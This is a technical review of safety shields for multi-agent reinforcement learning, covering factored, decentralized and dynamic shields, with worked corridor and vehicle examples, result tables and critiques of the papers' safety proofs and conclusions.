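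The vehicle from the cliff example shows how this would affect factored shields. It can lower its speed by 1 per step before it moves, so in calm air it travels one more cell after it starts braking at speed 2, and three more cells at speed 3. If it is in the last cell before a border at speed 2, it will cross even if the next region's shield refuses the crossing. The shield of its current region would therefore have to treat the border as a possible wall and make the vehicle slow to speed 1 before it reaches the last cell, even if the next region is empty. In regions three cells long, a vehicle could never enter at speed 3, because it would have only two cells to stop in. A designer could instead let agents request a crossing several steps ahead, but the receiving shield would then have to reserve space for them, which the 2021 algorithm doesn't do.

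ElSayed-Aly and colleagues state that each shield has a maximum number of agents, but they give no rule for what happens when that number is reached. The obvious rule is to refuse further arrivals. This is safe for agents that can stop, since the shields already allow for refused departures, but it can keep agents from reaching their targets. On the grid maps, agents stay at their targets, so two agents can permanently fill a region limited to two agents. A third agent whose target or only route lies in that region can then never enter it.

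A shield can also receive too many actions while its region still has free places. The algorithm includes requests to enter a region in the joint action that the shield checks, so each applicant takes up a place during the check. If one agent is inside and two at the border ask to enter, a shield with two places receives three actions, but its game covers only two. Some other procedure would have to choose between the applicants first. Giving every shield as many places as there are agents would solve this, but would lose much of the saving in computation.

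### Communication within the time step

Factored shields are local, but they still require communication, because each shield needs the positions of the agents in its region at the start of a time step. In the model, all agents observe the joint state, so these positions are already available, but real robots would have to measure or send them.

Each agent then sends its proposed action to the shield of its region, and an agent that wants to cross a border also sends its request to the neighbouring shield. A shield can respond only once it has all the proposals. The two shields' responses to a crossing agent must then be combined. The published algorithm uses a single procedure for every agent and shield, but the crossing agent could instead collect both responses and apply the rule itself. All of this must happen before any agent moves.

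The shields don't need to exchange answers during the check, because each one allows for a refusal by its neighbour. If the right shield waited for the left shield's answer before deciding about green, it could let green move up whenever orange got through. But a line of agents across several borders might then need one exchange per border, and with the four agents circling a corner, the four shields would be waiting for each other.

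This protection covers refused crossings but not lost messages. Suppose blue is in cell 2 and orange in cell 3, and the left shield approves "left" for both. If blue's approval gets lost, blue stays and orange moves into it. Melcer and colleagues say the 2021 tests on the grid maps assumed instantaneous local communication.

### Two agents on the four maps

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested factored shields on the same four grid maps as the centralized shield, with the same learner, CQ-learning, and the same training schedule. Each shield covered a block of 3 by 3 cells. There were again only two agents, this time because CQ-learning could not handle more. The agents had no collisions on any map. The table gives the average results after training, with the centralized shield first:

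| Map | Steps, centralized / factored | Reward, centralized / factored |
|---|---|---|
| ISR | 7.03 / 7.31 | 93.85 / 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 12.08 / 13.20 | 88.44 / 84.88 |
| MIT | 28.38 / 29.96 | 73.94 / 37.96 |
| SUNY | 11.97 / 14.02 | 88.44 / 83.77 |

The paper concludes that centralized and factored shields lead to policies of similar quality. Agents with factored shields took more steps and earned less reward on all four maps, but the conclusion is reasonable for ISR, and the gaps on Pentagon and SUNY are small. The conclusion doesn't fit MIT, where the reward fell by about half. Compared with CQ-learning without a shield, the factored version earned more on ISR and MIT and less on Pentagon and SUNY.

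ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that factored shields sometimes lead to worse policies because agents lose time when they switch shields. With two agents, this can happen only when they are next to each other at a border, and each delay adds one step. Such delays could explain the extra 0.3 to 2 steps in the table, but not the reward on MIT, where the agents needed only 1.6 more steps and earned 36 points less. An agent that reaches its target in 30 valid moves should earn about 70 points. Hitting a wall reduces the reward by 9 points more than a valid move does, so three or four hits per episode would produce the gap. Penalties for corrected actions could also produce it if the reported reward includes them. One or two failed runs out of ten may also have pulled the average down. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do not comment on the gap.

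The first author's dissertation, *Safe Sequential Decision Making in Uncertain Environments* (ElSayed-Aly, 2024), more cautiously describes the factored approach as more scalable and the centralized shield as closer to optimal.

### Four agents

The second set of experiments used teams for which a centralized shield was infeasible. In two cooperative navigation tasks, cross and antipodal, four particles must reach their own targets quickly without colliding. An agent's reward rises as it gets closer to its target, and each collision subtracts 1 point. The original environment is continuous, so ElSayed-Aly and colleagues restricted positions to multiples of 0.1. Each shield covered a 5 by 5 block of these positions. The agents were trained with MADDPG, which uses neural networks and scales to more agents than CQ-learning.

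They trained the agents for 20,000 episodes in each of 10 runs and counted every collision during training:

| Task | Collisions without a shield | Collisions with factored shields |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 207.2 | 0 |
| Antipodal | 14,419.2 | 0 |

Without a shield, agents collided about once in 97 episodes in the cross task and about 0.7 times per episode in the antipodal task. The antipodal task is the more informative test of the coordination phase because the shields have far more collisions to prevent. It also has four agents rather than two, so more than two can meet at a border in the same step.

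Learning converged in both tasks with and without shields. In the cross task the rewards were comparable. In the antipodal task the unshielded agents earned more but collided often, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues present as a trade-off. The task's name suggests that each agent's target lies opposite its starting point, so that the shortest paths meet in the middle. With a penalty of 1 point per collision, going straight through may earn more than waiting or making a detour, and any method that prevents collisions would then lower the reward. The experiment doesn't separate the loss caused by the rule against collisions from the loss caused by unnecessary refusals at the borders. That would take a comparison with a centralized shield for four agents.

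Xiao and colleagues later ran factored shields with four agents on grid maps and also recorded no collisions during training. They could not use factored shields in their particle environment because it is unbounded and the designer has to compute the shields for the entire space beforehand. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues expected that a designer could add as many shields as needed to monitor many agents, but neither paper tested factored shields with more than four agents.

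## 2022: a separate shield for each agent, without communication

Factored shields make communication local, but agents still have to exchange messages with a shield at every time step before they can act. In 2022, Melcer and colleagues removed this exchange by giving each agent its own shield, which reads only the label and that agent's proposed action. All coordination happens while the designer computes the shields.

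The method first computes a centralized shield and then splits it into individual shields, one for each agent. Together, these enforce the same rule as the centralized shield but usually allow fewer joint actions.

### Two reasons to communicate

Melcer and colleagues argue that a centralized shield relies on communication in two ways. The obvious one is that whether an agent's action is safe may depend on what the others do in the same time step. Their example is a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. Suppose ten agents can each press a button or leave it, and the number who press must be even. Of the 1,024 joint actions, 512 are safe, and each agent presses the button in some of these and not in others. But if one agent is free to choose while the others' actions are fixed, one of its two choices makes the number odd. Without communication, the agents must therefore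 agree on a single joint action in advance and give up the other 511 safe ones.

A set of joint actions is Cartesian if it has the form

A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

where each Aᵢ is a set of actions for agent i. Agents can then choose independently, because every combination of their individual choices is in the set. A shield is Cartesian if its set of safe joint actions is Cartesian for every shield state and every label that can occur there.

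The less obvious reason is that agents must know the shield's current state, which determines which actions are safe and is updated after each joint action. Melcer and colleagues adapt the water tank example to several agents, each of which controls its own valve. An agent sees the flow through every valve but not the valves' settings, and the flow through an open valve is random. If no water comes through another agent's valve, the valve may be closed, or it may be open with no flow by chance. If the rule limits how often a valve may switch, the shield's state depends on the settings, so the agents cannot always work it out from the flows.

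A shield is unambiguous if each agent can work out the next shield state from the next label, without knowing what the others did. This always holds when every label occurs in only one shield state, because the label then identifies the state. Melcer and colleagues note that such shields can enforce many safety rules, especially when agents observe everything.

### Why split an existing shield

The direct approach would be to use the abstraction to search for individual shields that together enforce the rule. Citing two older lines of work, Melcer and colleagues warn that this is hard in general and may be undecidable in some cases, meaning that no algorithm could solve every instance.

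Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, studied several processors with fixed connections between them. They proved that it is undecidable whether programs exist for these processors that jointly satisfy a temporal logic formula for every possible input. An algorithm exists for hierarchical arrangements, but no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time.

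The other line of work comes from Tripakis, one of the three researchers behind the 2022 method. In *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, Tripakis (2001) considered observers who each see only some of the events in a system and must together determine whether the whole sequence had a given property. An algorithm can check whether this is possible for one observer, but the problem is undecidable for two or more. A related control problem is also undecidable. Tripakis explains in *Decentralized Observation Problems* that the proof turns instances of Post's correspondence problem, a word puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general, into observation problems.

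These results do not settle the question for the 2022 shields, because they depend on processes having different information. Finkbeiner and Schewe proved in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* that synthesis is undecidable exactly when two processes each receive information from the environment that the other cannot deduce. Processes with the same information can be merged into one. In the 2022 setting, every individual shield receives the same label, and the only information it has that the others lack is its own agent's action.

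Whenever a centralized shield exists, a decentralized one exists too. A centralized shield never runs out of safe actions, so the designer can prescribe one safe joint action in advance for every shield state and label. Each agent does its part, and since it knows what the others will do, it also knows the next shield state. Conversely, individual shields that together enforce the rule form a centralized shield, so if no centralized shield exists, the designer can stop searching for a decentralized one.

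This trivial solution is safe but useless for learning, because the agents have nothing left to choose. The hard part is leaving them as much freedom as possible. Melcer and colleagues call a shield maximally permissive if no other shield allows everything it allows and more. They describe finding such a shield as fundamentally difficult in the general case, although they don't prove that it is undecidable. Their algorithm starts from the trivial solution and adds freedom where it can.

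### The splitting algorithm

The input is a centralized shield with states g and transition function δ. For each state g and each label l that can occur there, the algorithm collects the safe joint actions:

C(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) is a safe state of the shield }

It then builds a set Dᵢ(g, l) of allowed actions for each agent i, and a table R(g, l) that gives the next shield state for each possible next label.

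1. Pick any joint action from C(g, l). Each Dᵢ starts with agent i's part of it, and R records the next shield state under every label that can follow.
2. Take the agents in turn, and for each agent go through its remaining actions. For each such action, form all combinations with the actions that the other agents currently have.
3. Add the action if every combination is in C(g, l) and the next state remains identifiable. The next state stops being identifiable if two combinations lead to different shield states that the same label can follow. After adding an action, enter the new next states in R.

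Melcer and colleagues use a small invented shield to show how the algorithm can reject an action for ambiguity. From the current state, the allowed joint actions can lead to state 2, where the label is always L1, or to state 3, where it is L2 or L3. The algorithm then considers a new action for agent 2 that would make state 4 possible, where the label is L1 or L3. The agents could not tell state 4 from state 2 if they saw L1, or from state 3 if they saw L3. The algorithm therefore rejects the action, even though it causes no violation.

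Two further steps turn the sets and tables into one finite machine per agent. The machine stores the last shield state g and label l. When a new label l′ arrives, it looks up the current shield state g′ in R(g, l) and allows the actions in Dᵢ(g′, l′). All the machines look up g′ in the same tables, so the agents agree on the shield state without communicating.

### Who gives way in the corridor

In the six-cell corridor, suppose blue is again in cell 2 and orange in cell 4. Of the nine joint actions, only (right, left) is unsafe, because it puts both agents in cell 3.

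The algorithm might start from (stay, stay) and consider blue first. Moving left or right is safe if orange stays, so blue gets all three actions. The algorithm then checks "left" for orange against all three of blue's actions and rejects it because (right, left) is unsafe. Moving right is safe for orange in all three combinations. The next label is the new distance, which identifies the next shield state, so there is no ambiguity here.

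| | Orange left | Orange stays | Orange right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue left** | safe but lost | allowed | allowed |
| **Blue stays** | safe but lost | allowed | allowed |
| **Blue right** | unsafe | allowed | allowed |

The decentralized shield keeps six of the eight safe joint actions. This is the most possible, because a Cartesian set without (right, left) must leave out either "right" for blue or "left" for orange, which removes a whole row or column of joint actions. Blue may enter the middle cell at any time, while orange has to wait even when blue is moving away.

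If the algorithm had considered orange first, orange would have had right of way. Melcer and colleagues suggest shuffling the order of the agents for each state and label, so that no agent has priority everywhere, though in any particular situation the same agent still always gives way. They explain that an agent with priority cannot leave another agent without a safe action, but the agent with lower priority has to allow for anything the other may do. Where agents do not compete for space, the safe joint actions usually form a Cartesian set already, so no agent has to give way.

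The starting joint action can also affect how many joint actions the shields allow. Suppose the agents are in adjacent cells in the middle of the corridor, where six joint actions are safe. Starting from (stay, stay), the algorithm ends with four: blue may move left or stay, and orange may stay or move right. Starting from (left, left), it ends with only three, because it cannot add any action for blue when orange might move into blue's cell. Neither set can be enlarged, even though the second is smaller than the first. An action that failed the test once would fail again at the end, because the sets it has to be compatible with can only have grown.

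*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) avoids this by choosing a Cartesian set with as many joint actions as possible, which here would always be four. That requires searching many candidate sets, whereas the 2022 algorithm tests each individual action once. The largest set may also lack a joint action that the agents need to reach their targets, even when a smaller set contains it.

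With a coarse label, splitting a centralized shield into one shield per agent can block fewer additional joint actions. If the label gives only the distance between the agents, the centralized shield must block (left, left) and (right, right) whenever they are adjacent, because the label does not indicate whether they are next to a wall at the end of the corridor. The four remaining joint actions form a Cartesian set, so a decentralized shield can allow all of them.

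### The safety theorem

Melcer and colleagues prove that their algorithm turns a centralized shield that enforces a rule into a decentralized shield that enforces the same rule. They assume that every joint action is physically available in every state of the environment.

The safety proof follows a run of the environment under both kinds of shield and shows that two facts hold at every step. First, all individual shields have the same, correct record of the centralized shield's state. This is true at the start, and it stays true because the algorithm accepts an action only if the next label still determines the next state. Second, any combination of individually allowed actions is in C(g, l). This is true of the starting joint action, and the algorithm tests every new combination before adding an action. The centralized shield would therefore have allowed whatever the agents do under their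 individual shields, so the agents never leave safe behaviour.

Each agent must also always have an allowed action. It can take its part of the starting joint action, which exists because the centralized shield always allows at least one joint action.

The paper's counterexample shows why the assumption about available actions matters. Two environment states have the same label, but the only possible joint action is (a₀, a₁) in one and (a₁, a₀) in the other. A centralized shield can allow both joint actions, and the environment permits only the one available in the current state. A Cartesian set that contains both must also contain (a₀, a₀) and (a₁, a₁), which the centralized shield forbids. A decentralized shield can therefore allow only one of (a₀, a₁) and (a₁, a₀), and the agents get stuck in the state that requires the other.

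### Permissiveness and running time

If the centralized shield is both Cartesian and unambiguous, the algorithm accepts every action in each agent's set, so the individual shields together allow exactly the same joint actions as the centralized shield. Melcer and colleagues conclude that the decentralized shield is maximally permissive in this case. This is relative to the centralized shield, so if that shield was needlessly strict, the decentralized one is too. For all other inputs, they guarantee only that the result is at least as permissive as the trivial solution.

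The formal definition of "unambiguous" is slightly weaker than the condition the algorithm tests. The definition lets an agent use its own action to work out the next state, while the algorithm requires the label alone to be enough. Suppose two agents have two actions each, and all four joint actions are safe. If both choose their first action, the shield moves to state X, and if both choose their second, it moves to state Y. X and Y have the same label, while mixed choices lead to a state with a different label. Each agent could tell X from Y by remembering its own action, so the shield meets the definition. The algorithm would still reject an action and keep only two of the four joint actions. The permissiveness result needs the stricter property, which holds whenever each label occurs in only one shield state.

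The running time of the main step is

O(|G| · |L|² · |A| · Σ |Aⁱ|)

where |G| is the number of shield states, |L| the number of labels, |A| the number of joint actions and Σ |Aⁱ| the total number of individual actions. The algorithm visits each pair of state and label once, and one factor |L| comes from checking which labels can follow. Since only a few labels can usually follow a given state, Melcer and colleagues describe the time as linear in the size of the centralized shield. But that size includes the joint actions. With five actions each, six agents have 15,625 joint actions, so the splitting step also becomes exponentially more expensive as the team grows.

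### The four maps with independent learners

Melcer and colleagues tested the method on the same four grid maps as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, again with two agents, but this time the agents had to swap positions. The rewards were the same as in 2021, except that the agents received the +100 only when both had reached their goals. The label was the agents' relative position, so the same shield worked on all four maps.

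The synthesis tool produced a centralized shield with 71,130 states, many of them duplicates or unreachable. After Melcer and colleagues removed these, each label occurred in only one state, so the shield was unambiguous, but not fully Cartesian. Computing the shield took 273 seconds on a laptop, and splitting it took under 30 seconds.

The centralized shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions per shield state, and the decentralized shield allowed 22.07, about 95 percent as many. The trivial solution would allow one. The loss looks small partly because the average counts every relative position equally, including the many in which the agents are too far apart to collide. The losses occur when agents are close together, which is likely when they have to swap places. In the corridor with one free cell between the agents, the decentralized shield blocked a quarter of the safe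 joint actions.

The agents learned by independent Q-learning, which the 2021 experiments had not combined with a shield. Each agent trained for 2.5 million time steps and received a penalty of 10 whenever the shield replaced its proposed action. Melcer and colleagues repeated every configuration with 10 random seeds, for both fixed and random starting positions. The table gives the average return after training, with its standard error. The last column also gives, in parentheses, the average number of violations in 100 test episodes; there were none with either kind of shield.

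| Start | Map | Centralized | Decentralized | No shield (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ISR | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 90.0 ± 0.6 (12.3) |
| Fixed | MIT | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 72.8 ± 0.5 (0) |
| Fixed | Pentagon | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | 89.7 ± 0.3 (4.8) |
| Fixed | SUNY | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.4 (0) |
| Random | ISR | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | 83.6 ± 1.4 (2.0) |
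| Random | MIT | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 0.9 (0.4) |
| Random | Pentagon | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | 89.1 ± 0.3 (0.9) |
| Random | SUNY | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 77.3 ± 0.4 (0.4) |

Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither shield consistently does better, because the best result is generally within the margin of error. This is fair for ISR, and on MIT the differences are tiny. It is less convincing for two maps with random starting positions. The decentralized shield earned 8.1 points less on Pentagon, about 2.3 times the standard error of the difference, and 5.0 points less on SUNY, about 2.9 times the standard error. With fixed starting positions on SUNY, it earned 3.3 points more, a little over two standard errors. Eight comparisons with ten seeds each can produce one or two such gaps by chance, but the decentralized shield was behind on Pentagon with both fixed and random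 starting positions.

In an appendix, Melcer and colleagues also evaluated each trained agent under the other kind of shield. Agents trained under the centralized shield lost almost nothing when they switched to the decentralized one: with random starts, their return fell from 88.4 to 87.8 on Pentagon and from 78.1 to 77.5 on SUNY. The decentralized shield therefore still allows good policies. Agents trained under the decentralized shield improved only to 83.5 and 73.5 when they switched to the centralized one, so most of the gap arose during learning. The large standard errors on Pentagon suggest that a few runs ended with poor policies while others did well. Melcer and colleagues do not analyse the cause. Fixed priorities may make some routes harder for independent learners to discover, but they did not test this.

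The same test shows how much agents come to depend on a shield. After Melcer and colleagues removed the shields, agents trained under the centralized shield collided 50.6 times per 100 episodes on ISR with fixed starts. Agents trained under the decentralized shield collided 25.8 times, and agents trained without a shield collided 12.3 times.

### Particles with momentum

Melcer and colleagues designed a task to test whether a shield looks ahead. The grid maps do not test this, because no collision can occur if both agents stay put. In the new task, two particles move on a grid, and each action changes a particle's velocity by one unit in one of four directions or leaves it unchanged. Particle 1 starts 9 units above and 9 units to the left of particle 2, and both receive a reward of 100 when particle 1 is 9 units below and 9 units to the right of particle 2. They break the rule if they collide,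 pass through each other, or end up more than 10 units apart horizontally or vertically.

Because the particles have momentum, priority may also have to determine which one brakes. Suppose they are 10 units apart horizontally and drifting apart by one unit per step, with plenty of room vertically. At least one must brake immediately by accelerating towards the other. Of the 25 joint actions, 7 are safe. Without communication, neither particle can rely on the other to brake unless the shields prescribe it in advance. The largest Cartesian product of individual action sets that contains only safe joint actions has 4 of them, in which one particle must brake and the other may do anything except accelerate away.

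The centralized shield for this task had 170,348 states before pruning and took 326 seconds to compute. It allowed 21.67 joint actions on average, and splitting it into individual shields reduced this to 20.81. Its label contains only the relative position, so the shield computes the relative velocity from changes in position and stores it in its state. The individual shields can do the same.

The learners were deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the return of each action. They had no memory of past observations. In the fully observable version they saw relative positions and velocities, and in the partially observable version only positions. The results below are in the same format as before and come from 10 seeds for full observation and 50 for partial observation.

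| Observation | Start | Centralized | Decentralized | No shield (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | Fixed | 70.9 ± 5.8 | 82.8 ± 2.3 | 67.8 ± 3.0 (34.3) |
| Partial | Random | 70.8 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 1.4 | 33.2 ± 2.4 (115.7) |
| Full | Fixed | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 90.7 ± 0.2 (3.0) |
| Full | Random | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 93.7 ± 0.2 (2.8) |

With full observation, the two shields gave identical returns, and unshielded agents did slightly worse. With partial observation and random starts, unshielded agents broke the rule more than once per episode on average, since they could not see how fast they were moving. Shielded agents never broke it, because the shield tracked their velocity. This is stronger evidence for the method than the grid maps, although there were again only two agents.

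More surprisingly, the decentralized shield did better than the centralized one under partial observation, by 9.7 points with random starts, or more than four standard errors. The decentralized shield allows fewer joint actions, so it cannot make better policies available, and the advantage must come from the learning process. Melcer and colleagues did not explain the result in 2022, but in 2024 they examined how centralized shields can hurt independent learners.

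### What the method requires

The guarantee depends on the centralized shield, and so on the abstraction used to build it. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their abstractions, each with subtle but serious bugs, before they had accurate ones. These abstractions modeled two agents on a small grid with simple movement rules. Splitting the centralized shield passes such errors on to every individual shield without revealing them.

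Melcer and colleagues describe the grid abstraction as covering only how relative positions change, without any information about walls. But an agent that walks into a wall does not move as such a model predicts, and an agent following close behind may then run into it, as at the ends of the corridor. Melcer and colleagues do not explain whether the abstraction allows for blocked moves. No collisions occurred in the shielded test episodes, which suggests either that the abstraction allows for them or that such cases were rare in testing.

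All agents must also be able to compute the same label at every time step. They don't need to observe everything, as the momentum task shows, but the information they have in common must be enough for safety. Two robots that see only nearby objects, for example, may be unable to compute a common label from their relative position when they are far apart. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) calls the same-label requirement a strong assumption that most real-world tasks don't satisfy.

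Decentralized shields without communication cannot allow safe behaviour that depends on agents coordinating within a time step. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes them as strictly more conservative than the centralized shield in general. The rule about an even number of agents is the extreme case, where the shields allow only one safe joint action in each situation.

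Splitting the shield also does not shrink the safety game, because the 2022 method first needs a centralized shield for the whole team. Factored shields do shrink the game, but they need communication at every step, which the 2022 method avoids. Melcer and colleagues acknowledge that the centralized shield tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents, and they hope others will find better ways to compute it. None of their experiments had more than two agents.

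## 2023: shields that merge and split as agents move

In 2023, Xiao and colleagues replaced the fixed regions of factored shields with shields that follow the agents. Their method, model-based dynamic shielding, groups nearby agents, computes one shield for each group at run time, and regroups the agents as they move. They first outlined it in a two-page abstract, *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding*. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) classifies dynamic shields as an extension of factored shields.

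### The complaint against fixed borders

Xiao and colleagues' main example is the situation in which green lost a step in the corridor. An agent is not allowed to enter a cell that another agent is leaving across a border, because its shield has no information about whether the neighbouring shield will admit the other agent. Xiao and colleagues call such delays coordination overhead and say they lead to worse policies.

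A centralized shield avoids this delay but takes too much computation for larger teams. To support this point, they mistakenly cite the 2021 study as showing that centralized shielding "fails empirically for two-agent scenarios". In that study, centralized shields worked for two agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues failed to compute them only for larger teams. The objection does apply to the 2023 experiments, which use at least four agents.

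### One time step

Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next k steps. The designer chooses k. At every time step, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It divides the agents into groups, using their states and proposed actions. In a navigation task, agents that are close to each other go into the same group.
2. It looks for an existing shield with exactly the same group of agents. If there is one and it has not expired, the group keeps it. Otherwise the algorithm computes a new shield from the group's combined state.
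3. Each shield checks its group's joint action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Every agent whose action changes receives a penalty.

Suppose blue is in cell 3 of a long corridor, orange in cell 8 and green in cell 15. The algorithm merges agents that are at most two cells apart, and shields last four steps. Blue and orange walk towards each other, and after two steps they are in cells 5 and 6. No existing shield covers this pair, so the algorithm computes one, while green keeps its own for two more steps. If blue and orange then walk apart, they are three cells apart after one step, and each gets a new individual shield.

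Merging removes the delay at borders. When the blue, orange and green agents stand in adjacent cells and all propose to move left, the merged shield can allow all three moves at once. It can also allow the four agents to move clockwise around a corner, which factored shields block at every step.

The correction rule is looser than in 2021. The shield replaces an unsafe joint action with an arbitrary safe one and does not have to change as few agents' actions as possible. If two agents in a group of four conflict, the shield could therefore change and penalize the actions of all four.

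### Looking only k steps ahead

The designer can compute factored shields before training because their regions never change. Dynamic shields depend on where the agents are, so the algorithm has to compute them during the run. To make this fast enough, Xiao and colleagues limit the safety game to k steps by adding a step counter t to its states:

Gᵏ = G × {1, …, k}, starting from (g₀, 1)

δ′((g, t), l, a) = (δ(g, l, a), t + 1)

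Fᵏ = all (g, t) with g in F and t ≤ k

The solver then only has to consider situations that can arise within k steps. Read literally, the definition makes the agents lose every game, because the counter always passes k eventually. So the game has to stop after k steps, and the agents win if they have broken no rule by then.

Solving this game means running the deletion procedure for safety games and stopping early. A shield with r steps left allows an action if the next state is in Wᵣ₋₁, the set that remains after r − 1 rounds. On its last step (r = 1), the shield checks only whether the next state is itself safe.

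In the example of the vehicle near the cliff, the game needs two rounds of deletion, so a shield with at least three steps left blocks exactly the same actions as a shield with no time limit. But on its last step, the shield can let the vehicle accelerate at speed 2 with six cells left, as would any checker that tests only the next state. The next shield may then have to start from a state where braking can no longer save the vehicle, and the algorithm has no rule for groups without a safe action.

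### What the safety proof leaves open

Xiao and colleagues state that every state and joint action produced under dynamic shielding is safe. In their proof, a shield always monitors each agent and covers at least that agent's next k steps, because the algorithm recomputes any shield that would not. While a shield is in use, the 2021 proof for centralized shields applies, because the shield allows only actions that stay in the winning region.

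The 2021 proof also requires the game to start inside the winning region. The designer of a centralized shield checks this once, but with dynamic shields it must hold again at every recomputation. The proof does not show that it does, and the condition fails in the vehicle example.

The proof also doesn't cover agents in different groups. Their shields ignore each other, so the clustering has to merge them while they can still avoid a collision. On a grid where agents stop instantly, merging agents at most two cells apart is enough. Two cliff vehicles driving towards each other at speed 3 in calm air need a larger threshold. Each may cover three cells before the next clustering and covers three more after it starts to brake, so the algorithm has to merge them when they are 12 cells apart. Xiao and colleagues mention clustering by position as an example but give no distance.

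Researchers had already encountered the horizon problem with single agents. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) notes that its basic shield guarantees safety only until the planning horizon ends. It suggests handing control to a fail-safe planner when the shield finds no safe trajectory, or requiring every plan to end at a safe stop. *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses a more permissive version of the second approach, requiring each plan to end in a state from which the controller can always find another plan.

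Within a group, dynamic shields could adopt the safe stop by requiring all agents to be at rest and apart at step k, similar to the backup check of Zhang and colleagues in 2019. The algorithm could also recompute every shield at every step, so that no shield reaches its weak last steps. This is safe if k is larger than the number of deletion rounds the full game needs. Finding that number exactly requires solving the full game, which the method is meant to avoid, but for agents that can brake, the time they need to stop is a rough guide to it.

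### A learned model

The k-step game also needs a transition function, which Xiao and colleagues allow to be a neural network. The agents train this network at the start by taking random actions and recording what happens, with no shield to protect them.

They say the resulting guarantee holds with high probability, but they do not derive a probability or account for how prediction errors build up over several steps. A longer horizon helps the shield recognize unavoidable violations but relies on less accurate predictions. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which studies single agents, addresses this by simulating a limited number of steps and adding a learned estimate of how safe the final state is.

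### Cost and communication

An agent on an open grid can reach at most 25 cells in three steps. With five actions, this gives 125 combinations of position and action for each step of the look-ahead. Four agents with separate shields need 500 combinations, but four agents in one group need about 244 million. A centralized shield for four agents on a map of 230 cells needs 1.7 trillion, but the designer computes it only once. The algorithm has to recompute a group's shield whenever the group changes or the shield expires, and the agents have to wait for the result.

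Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes centralized shielding when all agents gather in one place, and they rely on the short horizon to keep the computation manageable. They report no synthesis times and say they have not analysed the time complexity, which depends heavily on the game solver, so it is unclear whether their shields could be computed in time on real robots.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the delay, although it uses a different method and a single robot. Its shield adapts as the robot discovers new obstacles. After a few minutes of preparation, each adaptation took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and recomputing the shield from scratch was up to five times slower. A delay of seconds may be acceptable for a slow warehouse robot but not for a car.

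Agents in a group also have to share their states and proposed actions before any of them can move. The published clustering step uses the states and actions of the whole team. A distributed version could let each agent contact only its neighbours, but groups can form chains. If blue is close to orange and orange is close to green, all three need the same shield, even when blue and green are out of each other's radio range. Merging therefore avoids waiting at borders but requires agents to exchange more information within the time step. Xiao and colleagues do not measure how much more.

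### Four agents on grid maps

The grid experiments compare CQ-learning without a shield, with factored shields and with dynamic shields. Each map has four agents with random targets. An agent loses 1 point per step and 10 per collision, and gains 100 for reaching its target. Xiao and colleagues average five runs and show results for four maps, although their text also mentions six. They do not explain how they ran CQ-learning with four agents, when ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could use it with only two.

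Both kinds of shield prevented all collisions during training. Agents with dynamic shields earned higher rewards than agents with factored shields and reached their targets in fewer steps. They also earned higher rewards than unshielded agents and eventually took about as many steps. These results support the claim that merging removes most of the delay.

The size of the benefit is harder to judge. The paper shows these results only in charts of the highest reward and the fewest steps reached during learning, which are a poor guide to a typical episode. Like the earlier grid tests, these tests cannot show whether the k-step horizon is long enough, because agents that stop instantly need to look only one step ahead.

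### Up to twelve particles

The particle tasks are harder because the agents have momentum. In *simple spread*, agents cooperate to reach their targets without colliding. In *simple adversary*, three quarters of the agents try to reach a target while misleading the others, who are also looking for it. For these tests, Xiao and colleagues assumed known dynamics and allowed the agents to brake.

They combined dynamic shields with MADDPG and with DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG builds on. One baseline adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour to the reward. Another combines MADDPG with control barrier functions, which restrict each control input to keep the system within a safe set. The table shows the average reward of each MADDPG version over ten test runs. Only the penalty version had collisions, and their average number is in parentheses.

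| Task | Agents | Dynamic shields | Barrier functions | Penalty only (collisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 4 | −77 ± 8 | −75 ± 6 | −84 ± 6 (1.3) |
| Spread | 8 | −112 ± 10 | −118 ± 12 | −119 ± 9 (10.0) |
| Spread | 12 | −129 ± 9 | −138 ± 11 | −141 ± 9 (38.2) |
| Adversary | 4 | −25 ± 3 | −23 ± 3 | −30 ± 4 (1.1) |
| Adversary | 8 | −1 ± 3 | −2 ± 5 | −5 ± 8 (6.8) |
| Adversary | 12 | 21 ± 9 | 18 ± 8 | 16 ± 8 (43.5) |

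The DDPG results are similar. Shielded agents never collided, while in the twelve-agent settings, agents trained with a penalty collided 26.5 times in *simple spread* and 33.2 times in *simple adversary*.

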